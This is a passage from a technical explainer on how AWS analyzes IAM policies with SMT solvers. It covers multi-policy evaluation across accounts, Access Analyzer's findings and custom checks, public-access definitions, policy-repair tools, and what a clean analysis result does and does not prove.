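  AND r matches "Photo/*" )
AND
( ( "111/Ace" = "111"
    AND a = "s3:GetObject"
    AND r matches "*" )
  OR
  ( "111" = "111"
    AND a = "s3:GetObject"
    AND r matches "*" ) )
```

Much of this formula compares fixed strings. The comparison of "111/Ace" with "111" is false, so the bracket that contains it can't contribute anything. The other two string comparisons are true, and every resource matches a lone star. What remains is:

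> a = "s3:GetObject" AND r matches "Photo/*"

Ace can therefore read any object in Photo, and these two policies give it no other access. The first large bracket would be false in case A, because Ace has no policy, and the second would be false in case B, because Photo has no policy.

The principal changes between the evaluations, but the variables a and r must keep the same values. Suppose that Ace's policy allowed only reading and the bucket's policy allowed account 111 only to upload. If each policy were checked separately, a solver would find an allowed action for both, a read for Ace's policy and an upload for the bucket's. The combined formula would require a to equal both "s3:GetObject" and "s3:PutObject", which is impossible, so Ace would have no access.

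The example fixes the principal in advance, but the tool can also leave it open, for instance to find out whether anyone in account 111 can read the photos. The model then has to connect the account to the unknown principal through conditions on strings, such as requiring the principal's name to start with "111/", because it can't just insert "111" as the account.

### Where the caps apply

For a request between accounts, AWS makes two evaluations, one in each account, and both must allow the request. Ace's account contributes Ace's identity-based policy and the caps on it, including service control policies (SCPs). The bucket's account contributes the bucket's policy and the caps on that, the resource control policies (RCPs). Put together, the rules for a request from Ace are:

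```text
allowed = no explicit deny in any applicable policy
  AND ( SCPs of account 111
        AND Ace's identity-based policies
        AND Ace's permissions boundary
        AND the session policy )
  AND ( RCPs of account 222
        AND the bucket's policy )
```

The bucket's policy counts as true here if it allows Ace, Ace's session or account 111. A cap that nobody has set also counts as true, as before.

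If the two accounts belong to different organizations, the SCPs of the bucket's organization have no effect on Ace. A company therefore needs an RCP with a Deny to keep outsiders away from its buckets even if someone writes a careless bucket policy. According to AWS's *How Amazon enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access*, an organization that turns on RCPs automatically gets one that allows everything and that nobody can remove, so leaving something out of another RCP's Allow statements doesn't block it.

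Within one account, AWS needs an Allow from only one side, so if Ace and Photo were in the same account, case B would succeed without a bucket policy. Case A would still fail, because a grant to the account doesn't give Ace access unless an identity-based policy also allows it.

In a talk that Dahan describes, AWS engineers explained such cases with a chain of four principals: the account, the role, a "boundary principal" and the session. The boundary principal exists only inside the engine, which uses it to evaluate the permissions boundary, and no policy can name it. If the resource's policy allows one of the other three principals, only the policies that come after that principal in the chain must also contain an Allow. SCPs must allow the request in every case.

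| Principal that the bucket's policy allows | Policies that must also allow the request, within one account |
|---|---|
| The account | SCPs, identity-based policy, permissions boundary, session policy |
| The role | SCPs, permissions boundary, session policy |
| The session | SCPs |

For a request from another account, all four must allow it whichever principal the bucket's policy names.

The chain makes two nearly identical policies behave differently. Both admit only Ace, through a condition that the principal's ARN must be Ace's, but the first gives the principal as Ace's account and the second gives it as a star. The star matches every principal in the chain, including the session, so within one account the second policy grants access without an Allow from Ace's identity-based policy, boundary or session policy. An administrator who relied on a boundary to limit Ace might not notice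 that access to this bucket doesn't depend on the boundary allowing it. AWS documents the exception for boundaries and session policies in a note under the rules for roles.

### Comparing the model with the engine

A solver can prove that no request in the model gives Ace access, but this proof is useful only if the model matches the engine. Barnett and colleagues tested the match by comparing their model, the engine's Java code, and a program they wrote in Scala to follow AWS's public documentation as literally as possible.

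Each test consisted of a set of policies, the users, roles or resources to which they were attached, and a request. The team generated tests for every combination of policy types, and of whether each policy allowed, implicitly denied or explicitly denied the possible principals. Randomly generated policies and requests would mostly have been meaningless together, and tools that derive tests from code would have struggled with the complicated data. The engine handles a billion requests a second, but the team needed only about 1,500 tests because six types of policy with three outcomes each have just 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

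The model and the engine agreed on every test. The program based on the documentation missed two edge cases, so AWS changed the documentation.

One of them involved NotPrincipal, an element that applies a statement to everyone except the listed principals. Suppose that the owner of Photo denies access to everyone except Ace:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "NotPrincipal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111:role/Ace"},
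  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

This statement also blocks Ace. The engine evaluates the bucket's policy for the other principals in Ace's chain, and the Deny matches account 111 and Ace's session because neither is on the list of exceptions. The owner can solve this by listing the account, the role and the session. But if Ace has a permissions boundary, the Deny also matches the boundary principal, which the owner can't list because no policy can name it. AWS now warns that such a statement always denies a user or role with a boundary, whatever exceptions the statement lists. It recommends using a Deny that applies to everyone and adding a condition that exempts Ace's ARN.

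An analyzer built from the old documentation could therefore have reported that Ace had access when the engine would have denied it. That mistake would give a security team a false alarm, and could also lead an administrator to deploy a policy that locks out a working program.

The tests varied how policies combine and relied on Zelkova to interpret each single policy correctly. Barnett and colleagues defend this choice by noting that Zelkova had been in production for over seven years and had itself been heavily tested. Still, another AWS project shows a kind of mistake that such tests can't find. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe how AWS replaced its authorization engine in early 2024 with one whose code they had proved to match a formal specification. To check that the specification matched the old engine, they ran both engines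 on live requests throughout 2023.

This comparison revealed seven mismatches. For example, the new engine ignored milliseconds in dates, while the old one took them into account. Others involved unusual wildcards and Unicode characters. All of these examples concern how a value in a policy matches a value in a request, so tests that vary only whether each policy allows or denies would miss them. After the team fixed the mismatches, the two engines agreed on 10¹⁵ requests.

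Live traffic includes odd strings and dates that nobody would think to generate, but it may never include a rare combination of policies, such as a NotPrincipal statement together with a boundary. The 1,500 generated tests include such combinations by design. They are good evidence that the model combines outcomes as the engine does, but weak evidence that it gets each outcome right.

### Speed and uses

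Combining policies doesn't make the analysis much slower. In a random sample of one million requests to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, the median response time was 182 milliseconds, and 99% of responses took at most 349 milliseconds. In 2018, Zelkova answered 99% of its questions, which were about single policies, within 160 milliseconds. The new tool saves time by reusing stored Zelkova formulas and discarding statements that can't apply to the principal in question.

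An Amazon security tool already used Zelkova to analyze several policies. Its developers had written their own code to merge identity-based policies and SCPs into one policy, with shortcuts to speed up the analysis. Barnett and colleagues ran 3,819 of the tool's requests through both systems. The results always matched, and the new system took about 100 milliseconds longer on average, or 1.31 times as long. However, identity-based policies and SCPs both belong to the principal's side of a request, so this agreement provides no evidence about delegation between accounts.

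The security tool's developers switched anyway. They preferred a model that had passed the conformance test over their own merging code, and switching also let them include resource-based policies. The tool regularly checks which principals can reach Amazon's most sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records.

Another team at Amazon uses the analyzer before changing an SCP, since one edit can affect every principal in a branch of the organization. The team checks that the new SCP doesn't permit access that should never be possible or block permissions that applications need.

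The third use is in an AWS service that sets up resources in customers' accounts. The service assumes a role with the necessary permissions, but an SCP or a resource's policy may still block some of the steps. It therefore analyzes all the relevant policies before it starts, so that its staff can work with the customer to fix problems that would make the setup fail halfway.

A model that is slightly too permissive is acceptable for a security audit, where it causes some false alarms, but not for the setup service, which would start work that AWS then stops it from finishing. This is a practical reason to copy the engine's behavior exactly instead of using a sound approximation.

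In 2025 the analyzer was an internal service that handled about two million requests a week. AWS now also offers customers "internal access findings", which evaluate several policies together to show who within an organization can reach a chosen resource.

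## What do AWS's analyzers report, and how do they choose the questions?

Zelkova can compare a policy with any requirement the policy language can express, but someone has to write the requirement first, and most AWS customers never do. According to *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, customers really want to know whether their policy is correct, which no program can determine without a description of what they intended. To use Zelkova directly, they must work out which properties matter, express them as queries and interpret the results. Some advanced users did so, and others filled in ready-made checks in AWS Config, a service that monitors how customers set up their resources.

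AWS found two ways to spare customers this work. One is to pick a requirement that most customers share, that a storage bucket should not be open to the public, and to define "public" for them. The other is to compute a short list of who has access and let the customer decide whether it is right. IAM Access Analyzer produces such lists. As Gacek explains in *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, this reverses the usual order of verification, because the tool first finds which properties hold and customers then say which of them they intended.

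### What counts as public

The S3 Block Public Access setting stops customers from attaching a public policy to a bucket. Its designers needed a definition of "public" that matches what customers mean by the word and is precise enough for a solver. The definition also had to work without any information from customers, so that they could turn the setting on with a single click (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*).

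Counting the people who have access wouldn't show whether a policy is too broad. An organization can contain hundreds of thousands of users and roles, and it may have good reasons to share a bucket with all of them. A policy that admits only users named Alice is broader than it may sound, because anybody with an AWS account can create a user with that name.

AWS instead infers from the policy whom the customer trusts. A value in the policy identifies a trusted entity if some particular party owns or controls it. Account numbers and organization identifiers qualify because AWS assigns them, while user names don't. Zelkova then checks for access beyond the trusted entities:

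> public = the policy allows at least one request that comes from outside every trusted entity

AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* applies this definition to three policies. One lets everyone in the organization o-12345678 read a bucket. This policy isn't public, however large the organization is, because it doesn't give access to anyone outside the organization.

The next policy is public, although it looks much stricter. It admits only a user who is named Alice, has the tag "finance", belongs to some organization, signs in with two factors, uses an encrypted connection and sends the request from the private address 10.20.30.40. A stranger can meet these conditions because he controls every value that the policy checks. He can create a user with that name and tag, set up an organization, turn on two-factor authentication and give one of his own machines that private address.

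The last policy has one statement that allows everyone and another that denies everyone outside organization o-12345678. A search for `*` wildcards would flag the policy, but the solver finds no outsider who would be granted access, so the policy isn't public.

Because AWS infers trust from the policy itself, Block Public Access can't detect that a customer has trusted the wrong party. If an administrator mistypes an account number, whoever owns the account with that number gains access, and the policy still doesn't count as public.

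*Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) reports that the check was already analyzing millions of policies a day. Since April 2023, AWS has turned the setting on for all new buckets. Several other services, including Config and GuardDuty, use the same check to report public policies but don't block them.

### Counting IP addresses

This definition is hard to apply to IP addresses. A company may own a large range of addresses, and a policy that admits only that range shouldn't count as public. But if every range counted as a trusted entity, a policy could admit every IPv4 address by listing all 256 /8 ranges and still not count as public. After talking to customers, AWS decided that a policy is public if it admits more than 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses, the size of one /8 range.

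To apply this rule, Zelkova has to count addresses, but D'Antoni and colleagues found no SMT solver that could do the counting exactly within a few seconds. They avoided the problem by grouping together all the addresses that a policy treats alike. Their example is a policy for a bucket with four statements, each of which covers every S3 action:

| Effect | Who | Source address |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Anyone in account 444455556666 | 201.0.0.0/7 |
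| Allow | A user named Alice | 14.0.0.0/7 |
| Allow | A user named Bob | 20.0.0.0/7 |
| Deny | Everyone | 14.0.0.0/8 |

The account in the first row is a trusted entity, so Zelkova drops that statement before it counts. Alice and Bob are only names, so their addresses matter. Alice's range covers the addresses that begin with 14 or 15, and the Deny takes away those that begin with 14. The ranges in the last three statements therefore form three groups:

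| Group | Number of addresses | Does the policy allow any request from it? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 2²⁴ | No |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 2²⁴ | Yes, from Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 2²⁵ | Yes, from Bob |

Replacing an address with another from the same group never changes the decision, so the solver needs to test only one address per group. The size of each group follows from the number after the slash. All of this fits into a single formula:

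```text
  (if the policy allows some request from 14.0.0.0 then 2^24 else 0)
+ (if the policy allows some request from 15.0.0.0 then 2^24 else 0)
+ (if the policy allows some request from 20.0.0.0 then 2^25 else 0)
> 2^24
```

The sum is 50,331,648, so the policy is public.

One of Zelkova's solvers, NFA2SAT, can't do arithmetic on such formulas. For its benefit, D'Antoni and colleagues also wrote a version that does the addition in advance. It computes the smallest combinations of groups that would exceed the limit, which here are the first two groups together or the third alone. The solver then only has to check whether the policy allows requests from every group in one of these combinations:

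> (14.0.0.0 allowed AND 15.0.0.0 allowed) OR 20.0.0.0 allowed

Bob's access makes this true.

The number of groups could in theory grow exponentially with the length of the policy, but in a random sample of 700,000 policies that contain IP addresses, no policy had more than nine groups, and the average was 1.1. The versions with and without arithmetic both took 8 milliseconds on average. The version with arithmetic failed to finish within AWS's 3-second limit on 13 policies, and the version without it failed on 7. Once NFA2SAT was included, it was the fastest solver on about 15% of the policies.

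The limit applies to the number of addresses a policy admits, regardless of who uses them. A policy can admit a range that an internet provider shares among millions of households and still not be public, as long as the range is no larger than a /8.

### From a policy to a list of findings

A yes-or-no answer about public access doesn't help a customer who has shared a queue with the wrong supplier. Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, instead reports who has access. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* explains its algorithm with a simplified policy that has three statements:

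```text
Allow  if the request comes from vpc-a or vpc-b
Allow  if the requester belongs to organization o-2
Deny   if the request comes from vpc-b,
       unless the requester belongs to organization o-1
```

Each statement is easy to read, but the Deny changes the effect of both Allows, so a reader has to consider all three together.

The algorithm first collects the values that the policy mentions. For this policy, all that matters about a request is whether it comes from vpc-a, vpc-b or elsewhere, and whether the requester belongs to o-1, o-2 or neither. This divides all possible requests into nine groups:

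| | o-1 | o-2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| vpc-a | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| vpc-b | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Elsewhere | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

Reporting all five allowed groups would be correct but longer than necessary, since the whole first row can be summarized as "anyone in vpc-a". Checking every group would also be slow for policies with many conditions.

To get a shorter list, the algorithm starts with the broadest possible finding, "anyone", and works down to narrower ones. For each candidate, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows a request that fits the candidate but none of the narrower candidates below it. If so, the algorithm reports the candidate as a finding. If not, the narrower candidates can describe the same access, so it moves on to those.

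| Candidate | Request that Zelkova looks for | Allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | From elsewhere, neither organization | No | Narrow |
| vpc-a | From vpc-a, neither organization | Yes | Report |
| vpc-b | From vpc-b, neither organization | No | Narrow |
| o-1 | From elsewhere, o-1 | No | Narrow |
| o-2 | From elsewhere, o-2 | Yes | Report |
| vpc-b and o-1 | From vpc-b, o-1 | Yes | Report |

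The algorithm skips the other three combinations of a VPC and an organization because the findings for vpc-a and o-2 already include them. After six queries, the customer sees three findings: access from vpc-a, access by members of o-2, and access from vpc-b by members of o-1.

The finding for o-2 is slightly too broad because it includes requests that members of o-2 send from vpc-b, which the Deny blocks. It doesn't exclude them because findings contain only positive conditions, which are easier to read than rules with exceptions. The paper proves that every allowed request fits at least one finding, so a customer who is happy with each finding can be happy with the whole policy. Checking the policy's statements one by one doesn't give that assurance.

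To evaluate the algorithm, the AWS team drew 1,387 policies at random from those in use and kept the 165 that had at least ten possible findings. The other 88% were too simple to be a serious test. On the 165, the algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding, except for one policy that took 2.3 seconds. It reported at most a fifth of the possible findings for 64% of these policies. It checked only 22% of the candidates for the median policy, but all of them for 15% of policies. The team did not test whether people who read the findings notice more mistakes.

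The lists can also be longer than they need to be. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AccessRefinery*, give an example with two patterns for file names and two address ranges:

> `dept*/user1.txt` may be read from 112.0.0.0/24
>
> `dept1/user*.txt` may be read from 113.0.0.0/24

The actual policy expresses these rules with one Allow and two Deny statements. Access Analyzer's algorithm produces four findings, one for each combination of a pattern and a range. Both patterns match `dept1/user1.txt`, so the policy allows that file from either range, and this one file is enough to justify the two extra findings. The original paper proves that its lists contain no redundant findings, but it assumes that any two values for the same key either don't overlap or lie one inside the other, and these two patterns overlap only partly.

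Kang and colleagues, of Xi'an Jiaotong University and Huawei Cloud, add a step that selects the smallest set of findings that still covers all allowed requests. On 506 real policies from one cloud customer, the original algorithm produced up to 80 findings for a single policy, and the added step cut the number by up to a factor of ten. Their tool also computed the initial findings for all 506 policies in 64 seconds, compared with 912 seconds for the original algorithm with cvc5 and 5,984 with Z3. The times for the original algorithm come from the researchers' own reimplementation, which used one solver at a time, so AWS's service may well be faster. The number of findings is more reliable, because the reimplementation and AWS's service gave the same findings on a set of small test policies.

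### Access Analyzer in 2026

Access Analyzer now covers much more than the findings it launched with. Its main analyses differ in what they read and how they work:

| Analysis | What it reads | What it covers | When it runs | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External access | Resource-based policies and other sharing settings, RCPs | 15 types of resource | About 30 minutes after most policy changes, and periodically | Solver |
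| Internal access | Identity-based and resource-based policies, SCPs, RCPs, permissions boundaries | Selected resources of 6 types | Daily | Solver |
| Unused access | Identity-based policies and activity records | Users and roles | Continuously | Activity records |
| Custom policy checks | Policies that the customer submits | Identity-based and resource-based policies | On request | Solver |

For external access, the customer chooses an account or an organization as the "zone of trust", and the analyzer reports access from outside it. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists the 15 types:

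- Storage: S3 buckets, S3 directory buckets, file systems and snapshots of disk volumes
- Databases: DynamoDB tables and streams, and snapshots of RDS databases and database clusters
- Messaging: SQS queues and SNS topics
- Code: Lambda functions and layers, and container repositories
- Security: IAM roles, encryption keys and secrets

The analyzer may cover only part of a resource type. For Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, it checks the policies on functions and layers but not those on particular versions of a function. For RDS, AWS's relational database service, it covers snapshots (saved copies) but not access to the live database. Customers must also create a separate analyzer in each AWS region, because each one covers only the resources in its own region.

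If the owner of the Photo bucket from the previous section chooses account 222 as the zone of trust, the analyzer reports that account 111 can read objects in both case A and case C, although nobody in account 111 can do so in case A. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the analyzer doesn't look at policies in outside accounts, partly to protect their owners' privacy. The finding is still useful because an administrator of account 111 could give Ace access at any time without telling the bucket's owner. If both accounts are in the same organization and the owner chooses that organization as the zone of trust, the analyzer reports no finding in either case.

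Like Block Public Access, the analyzer also ignores many conditions that outsiders could satisfy at will. In the rare cases when it can't fully determine whether a statement grants outside access, it reports a finding, because AWS prefers a false alarm to a missed exposure.

Some changes take longer than 30 minutes to show up. The analyzer rereads an account's Block Public Access settings only every six hours, and a change to an RCP is not analyzed until the next periodic scan, which can be up to 24 hours away. An administrator who blocks an outsider with an RCP may still see the finding the next morning, unless they request a new scan of the resource.

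Customers can archive findings that describe intended access. When they remove unintended access, the analyzer marks the finding as resolved. If the permissions or conditions change, it creates a new finding. Over time, the archive becomes a record of the access the customer meant to allow, which is close to a specification, though the customer never had to write one.

Internal access findings, which AWS added in June 2025, reflect the policies on both sides of a request. With the organization as the scope, the findings for Photo should include Ace only in case C.

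The customer has to select the resources, and AWS charges for each one, whereas external findings are free. The analysis doesn't work for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles. It supports only six types of resource: both kinds of S3 bucket, DynamoDB tables and streams, and both kinds of RDS snapshot.

Secrets are not on that list, so the internal analyzer can't report Nikhil's access to the secret in the first section. The external analyzer doesn't report it either, because Nikhil is inside the zone of trust. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes external and internal findings together as a comprehensive analysis of all possible access to a resource, but this can be true only for the six resource types that both analyzers cover.

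For unused access findings, the customer sets a number of days, and the analyzer reports roles, passwords, access keys and permissions that nobody has used in that time. It doesn't rely on a solver to identify past use. For some services, it can determine only whether a role has used the service, not which actions it has used. A rarely used permission can still be necessary. For example, a role that restores backups after a disaster might go unused for years.

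### Checks before deployment

All of these findings concern policies already in force. Custom policy checks test a policy before anyone attaches it, for example as an automatic step in a company's software release process.

| Check | What the customer submits | When it passes |
|---|---|---|
| No new access | An old and a new version of a policy | The new version allows nothing that the old one doesn't |
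| Access not granted | A policy and a list of sensitive actions or resources | The policy doesn't grant the listed access |
| No public access | A resource-based policy | The policy isn't public |

The check for new access applies Zelkova's policy comparison to the old and new versions of a policy. Customers don't need to write a requirement because the old version serves as one. For example, the check would fail if a developer replaced ArnEquals with ForAllValues:ArnEquals, the difference that left the SQS queue open in an earlier section. Customers who have a requirement can submit it in place of the old version. The university could submit policy B, which allows reading only from its own network.

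When a check fails, AWS points to the statement that grants the new access. The customer can then edit it and run the check again.

The checks consider only the documents the customer submits. If a developer adds an Allow for an action that an SCP blocks, the check for new access fails, even though nobody gains an effective permission. An unsafe policy can also pass this check, for example if the old version already made a bucket public and the new version does the same.

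### Repairing policies

A finding identifies a problem, but someone still has to rewrite the policy. In June 2024, AWS began to recommend replacements for policies that contain unused permissions. The customer can review a replacement and adopt it (AWS, 2024).

D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, present a tool called IAM-PolicyRefiner that computes a narrower policy from a log of past requests. In their example, an instructor named Emma sets up a bucket where teaching assistants will collect and grade homework. She doesn't yet know the folder names or network addresses, so she writes a generous policy and runs a rehearsal of the course. The tool then tightens the policy to fit the requests in the log. Three of its four statements change as follows:

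| Original statement | Requests in the log | New statement |
|---|---|---|
| List any folder | Lists `fall/sub/h1` and `fall/grade/t2` | List folders that match `fall/*` |
| Any action that starts with "Put", anywhere in the bucket | Uploads to `fall/grade/h1` and `fall/grade/t1` | Upload files to `fall/grade/*` |
| Any encryption action, with any key, from any address | Encrypts and decrypts with one key, from three addresses that begin with 10.226 | Encrypt and decrypt with that key, from 10.226.0.0/16 |

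A policy that allowed only the requests in the log would be tighter still, but it would block any student who handed in a file with a new name. The tool therefore keeps the structure of Emma's policy and changes only the values in it. Among the policies it can produce this way, it looks for the least permissive one that allows every request in the log. If several statements allow the same request, there may be no single least permissive policy, but the result still allows everything in the log and nothing that the original didn't allow.

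D'Antoni and colleagues tested the tool on 11 roles from AWS accounts that their coworkers volunteered, with three months of logs for each. It removed 76% of the allowed actions on average and took less than six seconds per role on a machine with 96 virtual processors. They used Access Analyzer's policy checker to confirm that every new policy was less permissive than the original.

They also checked whether the new policies would block legitimate work later. When the tool saw only the first half of each log, its policies allowed every request in the whole log. With less data, its policies sometimes blocked later requests. For one role, a policy based on the first tenth of the log allowed only 62% of the log's requests. This can happen because some logs begin with requests that create resources, and the requests that move or delete them come later. Three months of logs could also miss a task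 that runs once a year. If an attacker has been using a role, the tool would preserve the permissions that the attacker needs.

A second version of the tool starts from unused access findings. It leaves the original statements unchanged and adds a Deny for the unused actions. At first, the tool used a single pattern to cover all the unused actions. Because these came from different services and had dissimilar names, the only pattern that fit was a star, so the policies for all six roles in the test denied everything. After the researchers let the tool list several actions separately, it reduced the number of allowed actions by 57% on average and kept those that the findings didn't mention.

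*CloudFix* (2025) uses a large language model to repair policies. An administrator supplies a faulty policy and examples of requests that it should allow or deny. The system locates the likely fault, the model rewrites the policy, and an SMT-based check verifies the result. CloudFix can correct a policy that denies too much, whereas IAM-PolicyRefiner can only remove access. However, the administrator has to know which requests to give as examples, and those examples are a partial specification, which Access Analyzer does not require users to write.

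## What does a clean result prove, and does it need a solver?

AWS advises customers to archive or resolve their Access Analyzer findings until none are active. Any new active finding then comes from a recent change. For a single resource, a clean result from a completed scan means this:

A clean result proves that, in the analyzer's model of AWS, the policies it read at its last scan allow no request of the kind it looks for.

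A clean external access analysis means that the analyzer found no allowed request from outside the zone of trust. To conclude that the resource is safe, its owner also has to assume that the analyzer's model matches the policy engine, that the analyzer read every relevant policy, that it covers this type of resource, that nothing has changed since the scan, and that it looked for the access the owner is worried about.

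### How each assumption can fail

If the model differs from the engine, a solver can correctly prove something about the model that is false of AWS. An analyzer that treated ForAllValues:ArnEquals as ArnEquals would prove that the SQS queue from an earlier section accepts messages only from "mytopic", when in fact anyone can send them. Zelkova gets this operator right, but the evidence for its translation as a whole comes from testing and years of use. AWS has stronger evidence for Cedar. It used Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, both to write the program that turns Cedar policies into formulas and to prove that program correct.

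The solver can also make mistakes. If it returns a request that the policy doesn't allow, anyone can discover the error by evaluating the policy on that request. A wrong answer that no such request exists is harder to notice because there is no request to evaluate. Zelkova's 2018 design took the first answer from any of its solvers, so the solvers didn't check each other.

An analyzer can miss access if it doesn't read every kind of permission. For example, an encryption key's owner can give access through the key's policy or through a "grant", a separate permission that doesn't appear in the policy. A tool that read only the policy would miss access given through a grant. According to AWS, Access Analyzer reads both, so a customer may see a finding about an account that the key's policy doesn't mention.

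Access Analyzer can miss external access even for a resource type on AWS's list. The owner of an RDS database cluster can share the whole cluster with another account through Resource Access Manager. Access Analyzer examines only the cluster's snapshots, so it does not report the share.

Findings can also be out of date. The analyzer can take about 30 minutes to respond to a policy change, so if an administrator opens a bucket to the public at noon and closes it at ten past, the analyzer may not check the policy until the bucket is closed again. In rare cases, it receives no notice of a change and detects it only in the next periodic scan, up to 24 hours later.

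Finally, a clean result may not cover the access that the owner is worried about. Suppose that every role in a company can read the payroll bucket, and the owner doesn't want colleagues reading the files. If the zone of trust is the organization, the external analyzer correctly reports nothing, because AWS considers all sharing inside the zone safe. The external analyzer also doesn't report access that a policy grants to AWS's own services.

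An empty list of active findings doesn't always mean that every resource has a clean result. Customers can write rules that archive new findings automatically, and a broad rule may hide access that nobody has reviewed. An analyzer also stops producing findings if its status changes to "disabled", which can happen when the account that runs it stops being the organization's delegated administrator.

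### Requests that could never occur

The analyzer can also report access that nobody has. A solver looks for values that make a formula true, but AWS might never receive a request with that combination of values.

In the encoding that Backes and colleagues describe, each condition key has its own variables. Some keys belong to a single service, such as S3's prefix key. Suppose that a contractor's policy allows every action on every resource, provided that the prefix starts with "2026/". The administrator wants to know whether the contractor can send messages to a queue. Unless the formula also contains rules about which keys go with which actions, the solver can answer yes and offer this request:

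```text
a            = "sqs:SendMessage"
prefixExists = true
prefix       = "2026/"
```

A request to send a message to a queue has no S3 prefix, so the contractor can't use this permission. The model's author can prevent the false alarm by adding the missing fact:

> prefixExists IMPLIES (a is an S3 action)

Barnett and colleagues include such facts about principals. AWS restricts the form of a principal's ARN according to the principal's type, so their model links the ARN to the type. Without that link, the solver could produce a user with a role's ARN.

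Such rules must stay correct as AWS changes. If AWS began to use the prefix key for another service, the rule above would exclude requests that can occur, and the analysis would no longer be sound. Leaving the rule out is safer because it can cause false alarms but can't hide any access.

Some of the missing facts concern other people's accounts. A bucket's policy might require the requester to belong to both account 111122223333 and organization o-12345678. If the account isn't in that organization, nobody can meet both conditions. But Access Analyzer has no information about how outside accounts are set up, according to AWS, so it presumably can't rule out such a request.

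Access Analyzer often ignores conditions that outsiders can satisfy. This is safe in an Allow statement, which then appears to allow at least as much as it really does, but ignoring a condition in a Deny could hide real access. For example, if a Deny applies only to unencrypted connections, ignoring that condition would make it appear to block every request, including the encrypted ones that AWS allows. To remain sound, an analyzer that can't use a condition in a Deny must assume that the Deny might not apply.

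RCPs can also cause false alarms, because the internal analyzer may leave them out of its calculation of effective permissions when a customer runs it on a single account. In the example in AWS's *resourceControlPolicyRestriction*, an RCP blocks s3:DeleteObject, but the finding still lists deletion among the allowed actions, with a label warning that an RCP exists. If the customer analyzes the whole organization, the analyzer applies the RCP and drops the action from the list.

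### When the answer is "unknown"

Timeouts, one cause of Zelkova's "unknown" answers, are difficult to predict. AWS found with cvc5 that just rewording a formula can cause one. *Towards Performance Interfaces for SMT Solvers* (Candea, Cebeci and Pit-Claudel, 2024) describes the same problem in tools that check computer programs.

An unknown answer means that the solver has neither found a forbidden request nor proved that there isn't one. If a company treated it as safe, a pass might show only that the solver didn't find such a request in three seconds. The check would also be easy to evade, because someone could add complicated patterns to a broad grant until the solver returned unknown.

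Unknown answers may also be more likely than others to hide real access. In the 2018 comparison of solvers, the formulas on which Z3 and CVC4 often failed to finish were ones that had a solution. In a check for public access, a solution is a request that makes the policy public. The comparison left out formulas that no solver could settle, but it gives no reason to think those are mostly harmless.

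Treating "unknown" as a failure causes little trouble if that result is rare. When D'Antoni and colleagues tested two methods on policies with IP addresses, the better one timed out on about one policy in 100,000, few enough that a person could review them by hand. AWS has to plan for such failures on a much larger scale. In the talk *Zelkova*, Dunham, who leads AWS's Provable Permissions team, discusses how the service's guarantees to its users differ from those of services that don't use automated reasoning.

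In Access Analyzer, some failures appear as "error findings". AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings* describes four kinds:

| Error | What it means |
|---|---|
| ACCESS_DENIED | The analyzer doesn't have permission to read what it needs |
| INTERNAL_ERROR | The analysis failed because of a problem inside the service, which may be temporary |
| PRINCIPAL_LIMIT_EXCEEDED | More than 3,000 principals inside the account or organization have access to the resource |
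| PRINCIPAL_ERRORS_LIMIT_EXCEEDED | The analysis failed for too many individual principals |

A strict policy can cause the first error. If a key's policy admits only a role named Admin, it also blocks the role that Access Analyzer uses to read the policy. The limit of 3,000 principals affects the most widely shared resources. A script that counted only ordinary findings would show none for a bucket that 5,000 roles can read, so the bucket would look like one of the safest in the account.

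Errors can also make a problem appear fixed. If a policy change causes an error, Access Analyzer marks the earlier findings for that access as resolved and adds an error finding. For example, if a supplier can use an encryption key and an administrator then edits the key's policy in a way that locks out the analyzer, the finding about the supplier becomes "resolved" even though the supplier may still have access. A security team that counts resolved findings as repairs could therefore overstate how many problems it has fixed.

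### The case against solvers

In July 2022, Kaushik Devireddy, an undergraduate researcher at UCLA, gave a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec about rebuilding a simplified Zelkova. The program read AWS policies and used an SMT solver to compare how permissive they were, following the method in the 2018 paper. Devireddy (2022) recalls in *IRI Final Presentation* that another conference had accepted the project as a very rough idea, which left little time to write a prototype. One student could build such a tool, which suggests that the basic method is fairly simple given a general-purpose solver.

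Devireddy nevertheless concluded that Zelkova's formal guarantees were "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The abstract, *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (Kaushik, 2022), bases this on examples of reasoning about policies. It also points out that a verification is only as strong as its specification, and argues that Zelkova's method of comparing two policies makes broad specifications hard to write. The university's policy B illustrates the difficulty, since it needed a second statement just to set aside every action other than reading.

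The abstract still encourages companies to adopt the tools, especially to check policies before deployment, but it makes only cautious claims about how much value the formal methods add. One complaint in the talk was that some customers couldn't use Zelkova directly for such checks. Access Analyzer's custom policy checks now meet part of that need.

Some of AWS's own results support Devireddy's view. Most of the policies AWS sampled were too simple to test Access Analyzer's algorithm seriously, and Zelkova rarely needed its specialized solver for regular expressions. Most policies seem simple enough that a carefully written program could analyze them without a general-purpose solver.

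Simulators have also become much faster. Siow (2025), in *What would you ask a crystal ball for AWS IAM?*, presented Yams, a simulator that Netflix built for an environment with over 100,000 roles and about as many resources, or some ten billion role-resource pairs. Yams can simulate billions of combinations of permissions and return answers in seconds. Kerber (2025), in *Trust Issues*, presented another simulator, which explains how each policy statement affected the decision. The checking described in the first section would take millions of years because it covers file names and IP addresses, which have far more possible values than a company has roles.

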